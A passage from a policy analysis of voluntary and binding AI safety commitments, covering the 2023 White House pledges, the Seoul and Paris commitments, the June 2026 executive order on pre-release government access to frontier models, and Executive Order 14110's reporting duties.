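The dispute over "tracking" suggests that agreement on a phrase can hide disagreement about nearly everything it covers. AI companies, like the advertisers, can make promises whose meaning is not settled. "Testing a model before release" could mean a month of testing by outside experts or an afternoon of automated questions, and a company could do either and truthfully say that it had kept its word.

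Only a few companies build frontier AI models, whereas CISA has to write one rule for hundreds of thousands of organizations and the advertising alliance had to speak for a whole industry. Having fewer companies should make it easier to reach an agreement and to spot a company that breaks it. Testing may also threaten an AI company's income less than Do Not Track threatened an ad network's, because ad networks depended on the data that users wanted to withhold. But delays from testing hurt a company in a race with a few close rivals, so this advantage may be smaller than it looks.

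It is also much harder to measure whether AI companies' promises make any difference. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a binding law made every plant report its emissions in the same way, whether or not it was in the program. There is no equivalent data for AI. Scores of how well companies keep their AI pledges mostly reflect what the companies choose to publish, and rarely show what a company would have done without a pledge.

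Timing may be the biggest difference between these cases and AI. Do Not Track took about ten years to go from the FTC's request to a binding duty in one state, and the pipeline rules came seven years after the NIST framework. Several of the binding measures also followed a disaster that exposed gaps in the voluntary approach. Colonial Pipeline was running again within a week, and the government could write rules for the next attack. A government that waits for a similar warning about AI assumes the country can recover from the first serious accident.

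## Company safety pledges from the White House in 2023 to Paris in 2026

Advertisers made their Do Not Track promise at a White House event in 2012. The leading AI companies did something similar on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

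Officials said they wanted laws to follow the companies' promises, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the administration was preparing an executive order and planned to seek bipartisan legislation. Fortune (2023) reported that the administration had also consulted other countries about the pledge.

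In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm accepts a voluntary duty to prevent a law. The White House did not publicly offer that exchange, since it said it would pursue legislation as well. The companies may have doubted that Congress would act, wanted a say in whatever came next, or thought the promises would demand little of them. The pledge remains in effect under its own terms because Congress has not passed a law on the same issues. It outlasted Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

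The table lists the eight promises. The last column gives the 16 companies' average score on each, taken from a paper. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* measured how much of each promise the companies could back up with public evidence.

| Promise | What the companies agreed to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers, known as red-teaming | 35% |
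| Information sharing | Work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Model security | Protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make a model work, from hackers and insiders | 17% |
| Outside reports | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find flaws | 34% |
| Labeling | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
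| Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models | 64% |
| Research | Prioritize work on bias, privacy and other risks to society | 55% |
| Public benefit | Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

### What the wording left open

Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The White House gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of models a new one would have to beat. This exempted every model already in use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the clause also left out any new model no more capable than GPT-4, and probably narrower systems as well.

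The word "current" is ambiguous too. If it means current as of July 2023, the clause covers almost every leading model since then. If it means current on the day a model comes out, the clause covers only a model that beats everything else on the market, and a company that releases the second-best model has promised very little about it. In September 2023, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. Several companies that joined that month were well behind the frontier, so many of the promises might never have applied to them under the original wording.

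Other phrases leave the companies to decide how much to do. They agreed that, when designing tests, they would "give significant attention to" risks such as biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, but the pledge does not specify how long to test, which outsiders to involve or what results would be alarming. None of the eight promises requires a company to hold back a model that does badly on the tests.

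The companies also agreed to "work toward information sharing," without setting a date or specifying which dangers they must report. All 16 earned credit for taking part in a forum by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

A third phrase, "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams," leaves open whether such a team can stop a release or only object to it. The same sentence includes a commitment to "protecting children." Meta received credit for this because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

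### What companies could show by the end of 2024

To score the companies, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani divided the pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from its wording. They then searched what each company had published by December 31, 2024, for evidence that it had done what each indicator described. They did not count leaks or press reports, so a company's score depended on what it chose to disclose. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The team settled the rest by discussion and attributed much of the initial disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording.

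The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A table in the paper shows an average of 23% because Palantir has full marks there, while the introduction lists it among the zeros. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The chemical industry's record on accidents suggests that companies should have done well here, since theft would hurt them directly. But they have a good reason not to describe their defenses in public, so the low score may reflect secrecy more than poor security.

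The high score for labeling is also misleading. Half the companies made no audio or image models and received most of their credit for having nothing to label. The other half still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other promise, but many of them followed an existing industry standard. The only indicators that all 16 companies met were joining a forum and reporting what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway.

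A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The scores also give full credit for some small steps, since the researchers often had to decide what would satisfy a vague promise.

It is even harder to tell whether the pledge changed anything, because a company that was already testing its models in 2022 would get the same score as one that started because of the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was a better fit for the first group's ordinary business practices. Some promises made little sense for the later companies, several of which mostly did not develop models. The researchers suggest that companies report, perhaps six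 months after making a commitment, what they have done for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

For the pledge's first anniversary, MIT Technology Review had asked the original seven companies about it directly, and six replied. Their answers gave decent evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues reached largely the same conclusions from public documents.

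### The Seoul commitments

By then, governments had started holding international summits on AI. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 29 governments signed a declaration about identifying risks and developing policies to deal with them. Four leading developers also agreed to pre-release access, which means letting a government or outside tester examine a model before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

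At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more specific pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. The companies repeated the White House promises in a single sentence, as "current best practices," and added several more. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

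Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds for the levels of severe risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below those thresholds. The White House pledge had nothing comparable.

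The companies set their own thresholds. They agreed to take input from "trusted actors," including their home governments "as appropriate," but no one else had to approve the thresholds. They could change their approach later if they published an update with their reasons. Two companies could therefore test the same model, find the same danger and reach opposite decisions about releasing it without either breaking its pledge.

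This helps explain how such a varied group could agree to a strong promise. In the example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, separate duties let the more worried companies test for longer than a common text could require. The Seoul text similarly has every company promise a framework but lets each decide how strict to make its own. Ash and Cedar can both sign it, although the public may assume that they have agreed to the same thing.

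Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves."

### Who published a framework

The Seoul pledge was much easier to check than the White House one, because it asked for a document by a set date. The deadline was February 10, 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A month later, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with published policies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, although xAI's policy was still a draft.

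Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfill the pledge, since a framework can lack a threshold that anyone could test. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories had not met every part of the pledge. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta and xAI also appear on METR's list.

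The number of signatories later rose to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty had still not kept the promise to publish. They included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. According to an undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had also published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

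Defenders of voluntary pledges can still point to these figures as a success. Before Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Seven of the other 13 original signatories published one within ten months. This is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores because it includes a count from before the pledge as well as after. Some of the seven might have published a policy anyway as their models improved, but it is unlikely that so many would have done so by the deadline without the pledge.

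California then made this practice law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators had a dozen existing frameworks to study, and companies that had already written one had less reason to oppose the requirement. Liu recommends roughly this path from voluntary trial to law. California's example also suggests that the most useful part of the Seoul pledge may have been the published frameworks, which legislators could copy and critics could quote.

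The promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous is harder to assess. A company whose models are far below its own danger threshold keeps the promise without doing anything. If a model does get close, the company can revise the threshold, and outsiders would have to judge whether it did so because the science had improved or because a rival was about to release a model.

### The 2025 Paris declaration

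The French summit of February 2025 also produced a declaration for governments on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India. It called for AI that is open, ethical, safe and accessible to poorer countries, but gave companies no enforceable duties.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration 15 months earlier, when each had a different government.

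Underdal's law would predict a text weak enough for every necessary party to accept. Yet the United States and Britain, two of the most important countries in AI, did not accept this one, apparently for quite different reasons. Softening the text might have helped with the Americans, but the British had complained about what was missing. The Do Not Track talks had a similar problem, since some participants preferred no standard to a weak one.

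### The 2026 Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron tried again on November 9, 2026, this time with companies as well as governments. About 50 people joined the talks by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

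The list was still changing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. The US already had its own accord with six AI companies, from September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

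Some of the promises go beyond those made in Seoul. Developers agreed to build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and when only their own staff are using them. Governments agreed to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so people can compare them.

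The promise on outside testing is much weaker. In a single sentence, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements." A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models can read this as a promise to continue, while a company that allows no outside testing can decide that it would not be appropriate.

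The declaration also calls for "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards," but only those that national authorities have set or recognized. This adds no obligation for companies where those standards are already binding or where no authority has set any.

On other subjects, the signatories avoided making commitments. Developers "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip the safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download, and the importance of addressing this danger while preserving the models' benefits. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs all publish or host such models, which may explain the careful wording. On serious incidents, the signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help."

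The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but it does not ask the signatories that missed the Seoul deadline to publish their frameworks. Mistral was one of those signatories, according to METR's list.

### Whether more signatures meant weaker terms

The three main company pledges do not get weaker as more companies sign, as we would expect them to if the need for consent explains weak agreements.

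| Pledge | Companies | Deadline | Promise about a model that proves too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | None | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | A published framework by February 2025 | Not to develop or release it, under limits that each company sets |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 at first | None | To have a way of shutting it down, with no common limits |

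The Seoul pledge had the most signatories, from the widest range of countries. It also contained the strongest promise and was the only pledge with a deadline. When the White House pledge grew from seven companies to 15, its new scope clause covered more of the new signatories' models than the old clause would have.

Underdal's law is about the least willing party whose consent is necessary, so the number of signatories may not matter much. One reluctant company in a group of seven can weaken a text as much as one in a group of 20. But the law also depends on parties expecting to do what they sign. If breaking a promise carries no penalty, a reluctant company can sign strong terms and ignore them instead of bargaining for weaker ones. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a proper framework nine months after the deadline. Some may have signed intending to publish one, but either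 way the drawback of wider membership was weaker compliance rather than weaker wording.

The Paris Call is harder to explain. With Google, Meta and the US government absent, the remaining parties should have been able to agree on stricter terms, as Ash and Birch could without Cedar. They may not have wanted to accept costs that Google would avoid. The declaration remains open to new signatures, so the organizers may also have kept the terms loose to let absent countries and companies join later. Or companies may have avoided promising documents by a certain date because they had learned from Seoul that someone would check. Little public evidence exists about the negotiations, and three pledges are too few to show which explanation is right.

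Google did join something less demanding. On December 4, 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles for "human-centred" AI that grew out of a September meeting with King Charles III. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the foundation said they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

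## The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The order gives federal agencies tasks and deadlines but, like the summit pledges, sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. A month earlier, a senior official had talked about a much stricter policy. The signed text and a leaked draft are both public, so anyone can check what changed, but the accounts of why come mostly from anonymous officials and industry sources.

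### Mythos and the talk of licensing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a small group of technology and financial companies. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the risks to their industry. OpenAI soon had a model that was almost as capable, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Preventing misuse therefore no longer depended on the caution of one company.

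The government was already testing new models by agreement with their developers before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's successor to the US AI Safety Institute, had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that MeriTalk dates to August 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise block. Any improvements companies then make to their products are voluntary.

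CAISI makes a separate agreement with each company, so one reluctant company cannot delay the others. Meta had still not signed in late June, despite pressure from the White House, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The other five companies already had agreements.

On May 6, the day after CAISI's announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, went much further. He told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which new models would come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) licensing system, a company may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Scholars at AEI, a conservative think tank, objected that AI models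 are not drugs and that the comparison was a poor guide to policy.

Officials had also considered a draft order that would have required companies to give the government early access, according to anonymous sources in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Neither idea was adopted. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." CSIS reports resistance from the technology industry and from within the White House. It is unclear whether a lack of legal power was part of the reason.

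The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also competing to run the tests, which Commerce wanted to keep at CAISI. The intelligence agencies had some grounds for their claim, since CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information about threats. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that CAISI removed the details of its May agreements from its website within days of announcing them.

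### The canceled signing

The White House began describing the planned order to industry officials on Tuesday night, May 19, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. By then the order called for only a voluntary review. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

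Trump gave reporters his reasons, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, that the United States was leading China in AI, and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. It is less clear who persuaded him.

The best-supported account concerns David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March and still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* summarizes reports from the Washington Post and Politico. Three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had indicated he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to warn that future administrations might make the voluntary reviews mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff who had worked on the order. All of this comes from unnamed officials, but several news organizations had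 sources for his role.

The evidence about Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is weaker. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men, like Sacks, spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the two men helped persuade the White House to stop. Musk called this false and said the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign." Meta made the same point about Zuckerberg, according to an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Musk and Meta accept that the conversations took place but say they came after the decision, and so could not have caused it.

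There are also less dramatic explanations. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions reports that the top chief executives could not come at such short notice and would have sent deputies. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation." If so, Trump may already have been inclined to say no, and Sacks may only have encouraged him.

OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they supported the order, but others in the industry wanted to cut the government's access period from 90 days to 14. An industry source told Axios that companies also had practical questions, such as whether they could still share a model with allied governments while American officials were examining it.

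Many of Trump's supporters wanted more than the draft offered. That week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 allies had urged him to require tests and government approval for powerful models. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% favored government testing before release and 87% favored letting the government block models that threaten national security. Stigler's theory would lead us to expect a few well-connected people to prevail over a majority like this, but he was describing an industry with a common interest, and two of the leading AI companies were on the other side.

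### What changed before June 2

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order over the next week and a half, according to officials who spoke to WIRED. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Trump approved a revised version after a White House meeting on Monday, June 1, which Sacks joined by phone. By then Trump believed enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window. He signed the order in private on June 2.

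If these accounts are right, company executives helped bring the order back as well as helping to stop it.

The two texts are almost identical. The period of government access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. The other notable change, as the lobbying firm BGR pointed out, was that the lead agencies must also consult the secretary of commerce. The May draft had named only the director of NIST, who works for the secretary. Adding the secretary may have been a small concession to the Commerce Department in its contest with the intelligence agencies.

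A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one, as well as the shorter review window. The source also says that he and another official pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. But the leaked May draft already had the voluntary framework and the clause, word for word. Sacks may have won these points earlier or defended them in the final talks, but he did not need to cancel the signing to get them. The cancellation delayed the order by 12 days and cut 60 days from the review window. It did not turn a binding rule into a voluntary one.

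Shortening the window changed less than it might appear to, because the figure is a maximum in both versions. A company can offer the government a week, or nothing at all, without breaching the order. Companies still had reasons to care about the maximum, since officials could expect it of cooperative companies and a later law might use it as a starting point.

### How section 3 works

Most of the order concerns the government's own computer systems. It directs agencies to strengthen their defenses and hire more security staff. It also puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where agencies and willing companies can coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 4 directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Görgen contrasts this criminal liability for users with the voluntary arrangements for developers, although these criminal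 laws already applied to hackers before the order.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other agencies 60 days to set up a process with the following steps.

| Step | Who decides | What the order leaves open |
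|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: tests of how well a model can hack | The agencies | What the tests are, since they are classified |
| Designation as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | How a developer could challenge the decision |
| Government access for up to 30 days | The developer, which may refuse | What happens if officials find a serious danger |
| Early access for "trusted partners" | The developer and the government together | Who qualifies, and how long early access lasts |

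The agencies first build the benchmark. The NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, then sets the level of hacking ability at which a model is covered. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on has reached that level. Designation alone does not oblige the developer to do anything. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

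If the developer agrees, officials then get access to the model under rules that protect the company's secrets. Just Security pointed out that the 30 days run before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners," although news reports often described this as a review before public release. These partners get the model early so that they can fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. The public may get it later, but the order has no timetable for that. A developer and the government could agree to keep a model within this group indefinitely.

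Nothing in section 3 lets officials delay or block a release. Even if a test convinced the NSA that a model could shut down a power grid, the developer could release it the next day without breaching the order.

### The two disclaimers

Section 3(c) prevents agencies from reading section 3 as permission to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Sacks praised the signed order, saying it "expressly forbids" such a system, as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported. This overstates the clause, which does not prohibit licensing under some other authority. Section 5 also preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Within weeks the administration used one of those powers, over exports, to restrict access to Anthropic's models.

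The president also gave up very little by including the clause, because neither version of the order names a statute that would let him license AI models. The clause's main use was to reassure people like Sacks, but Sacks still feared that a later administration would make the reviews mandatory.

Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company could not use the order to sue if it thought the NSA had misjudged its model, or if officials refused to accept the company as a trusted partner. A member of the public could not use it to make the government test a model. Other laws, such as contract and trade secret law, might still allow a lawsuit.

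### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary part of the process with AI developers. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that officials were discussing release standards with companies by early July. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July which models would count and whether the review was truly voluntary.

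On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework had been finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The next day, officials went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

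The administration did not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which outside observers had expected to read. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

People familiar with the talks have described some of its contents. It reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A source told Nolan that it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they want models that are nearly ready to launch rather than early versions. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment that logs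 every use and limits employees' access. Nolan infers that a developer's own staff may have to restrict their use of the model during this period. That would be a significant demand, because companies often use new models internally well before release.

Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable because a published test could show hackers which abilities to look for. That reasoning does not apply to the length of a review, the choice of trusted partners, or what a company has promised to do. Researchers could score companies on the 2023 White House pledge because its text was public, but outsiders cannot tell what a company promised under the August framework or whether it has complied. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that "it doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in the rulebook.

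### Smaller developers' complaints

Smaller companies had less say in the framework and know less about it. A person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended. Just Security notes that the order has the agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The order also lacks criteria for choosing trusted partners. The law firm A&O Shearman responded by urging companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves to be chosen. Large companies that already have lobbyists in Washington will find this easier.

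Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The framework appears to leave open-weight models out, and some of these developers do not know whether they could submit one.

Being left out could also be an advantage. A small company that does not have to wait 30 days can release its model sooner than a larger rival that has agreed to a review. It is too early to say which effect will be larger. The exclusion creates a more obvious security problem, because some of the models that most concern Washington are open-weight ones from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

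### Why the order stayed voluntary

CSIS sees the delay and the softer text as support for the view that leading technology executives "hold an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. The shorter window is good evidence of some influence, since companies had asked for one. But those that wanted 14 days got 30, which CSIS thinks was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials worried about innovation. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway."

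CSIS also doubts that the order changes much in practice. Five major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and the order mostly extends this testing to more agencies. We would expect this if officials could ask only for what most companies were willing to give. But Underdal's law does not fit the 30-day figure very well. If every company had needed to agree, the limit would have been 14 days or less. Trump did not need every company's signature, only enough support to feel comfortable issuing the order, and any company that disliked 30 days could decline to take part.

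Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, put more weight on how the president makes decisions. They wrote on May 26, when the order seemed dead. The draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, yet a few calls had been enough to stop it. They concluded that voluntary measures were the most this administration would accept on AI, rather than a starting point, and that the real objection was to the government "having any settled role at all." The signing a week later counts against the second conclusion, because the order gives the NSA and other agencies a settled role. But the order is still voluntary, which is consistent with the first.

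The lack of a statute, which Just Security stresses, explains why neither version of the order required anything of developers, regardless of who called the president. But it does not explain why Trump withdrew a voluntary order. Just Security also argues that large companies confident of their access to officials may prefer informal arrangements to a law, because they can help shape decisions that would otherwise follow fixed rules. If so, companies could be supporting the order to protect their position. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support is consistent with this explanation, but also with a sincere concern about hacking.

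The order's defenders think a lighter approach is better policy. Before the signing, Sacks argued that government approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist," because Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He also expected Chinese and other developers to have models with advanced hacking abilities within six months. If so, holding back American models would gain little time, and the government would do better to strengthen its own defenses, which is what much of the order does. His point about Anthropic is less convincing because it depends on every future developer being equally careful.

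Delay is also a real drawback. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accept that a company taking part in a 90-day review would release its models later than a rival that refused. They also question whether CAISI has enough staff, noting that companies recently released six models in three months. A 30-day limit eases both problems.

Still, a voluntary review can slow American companies down only if they feel unable to refuse. Some critics think this happened. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the process "a licensing system in disguise." He points to the export restrictions on Anthropic's models and to OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request. He considers this worse than formal licensing by an agency like the FDA, which has to follow known procedures and is subject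 to congressional oversight, because AI companies have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. Londoño opposes drug-style approval for AI, while Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted Trump to sign the May draft, but all three think Congress should now write the rules.

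## Two executive actions that did bind: the 2023 reporting rule and the 2026 export-control letter

The order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, disclaimed mandatory licensing and imposed no duties on AI companies, but two other executive actions did impose duties. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report on their largest training runs. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Neither measure needed a company's consent, because officials relied on statutes Congress had already passed.

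### What companies had to report

Most of Executive Order 14110 instructed federal agencies. One section went further and directed the Commerce Department to demand information from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defense. The section covered companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models," which are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

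Danger of this kind is hard to measure before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce settled on something better, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common approximation for the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that a model learns and tokens are the word fragments it learns them from. A model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The duty therefore probably covered no model on sale in 2023, only what companies built next. For models that learned mainly from biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold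 was 1,000 times lower.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The main threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who owned the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from spies and hackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. In the White House pledge three months earlier, companies had promised only to "work toward" sharing information. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who willfully refuses to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.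 The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term would presumably matter more to its executives.

The duty stopped at information. A company could report that its model was good at designing pathogens and release it the next day.

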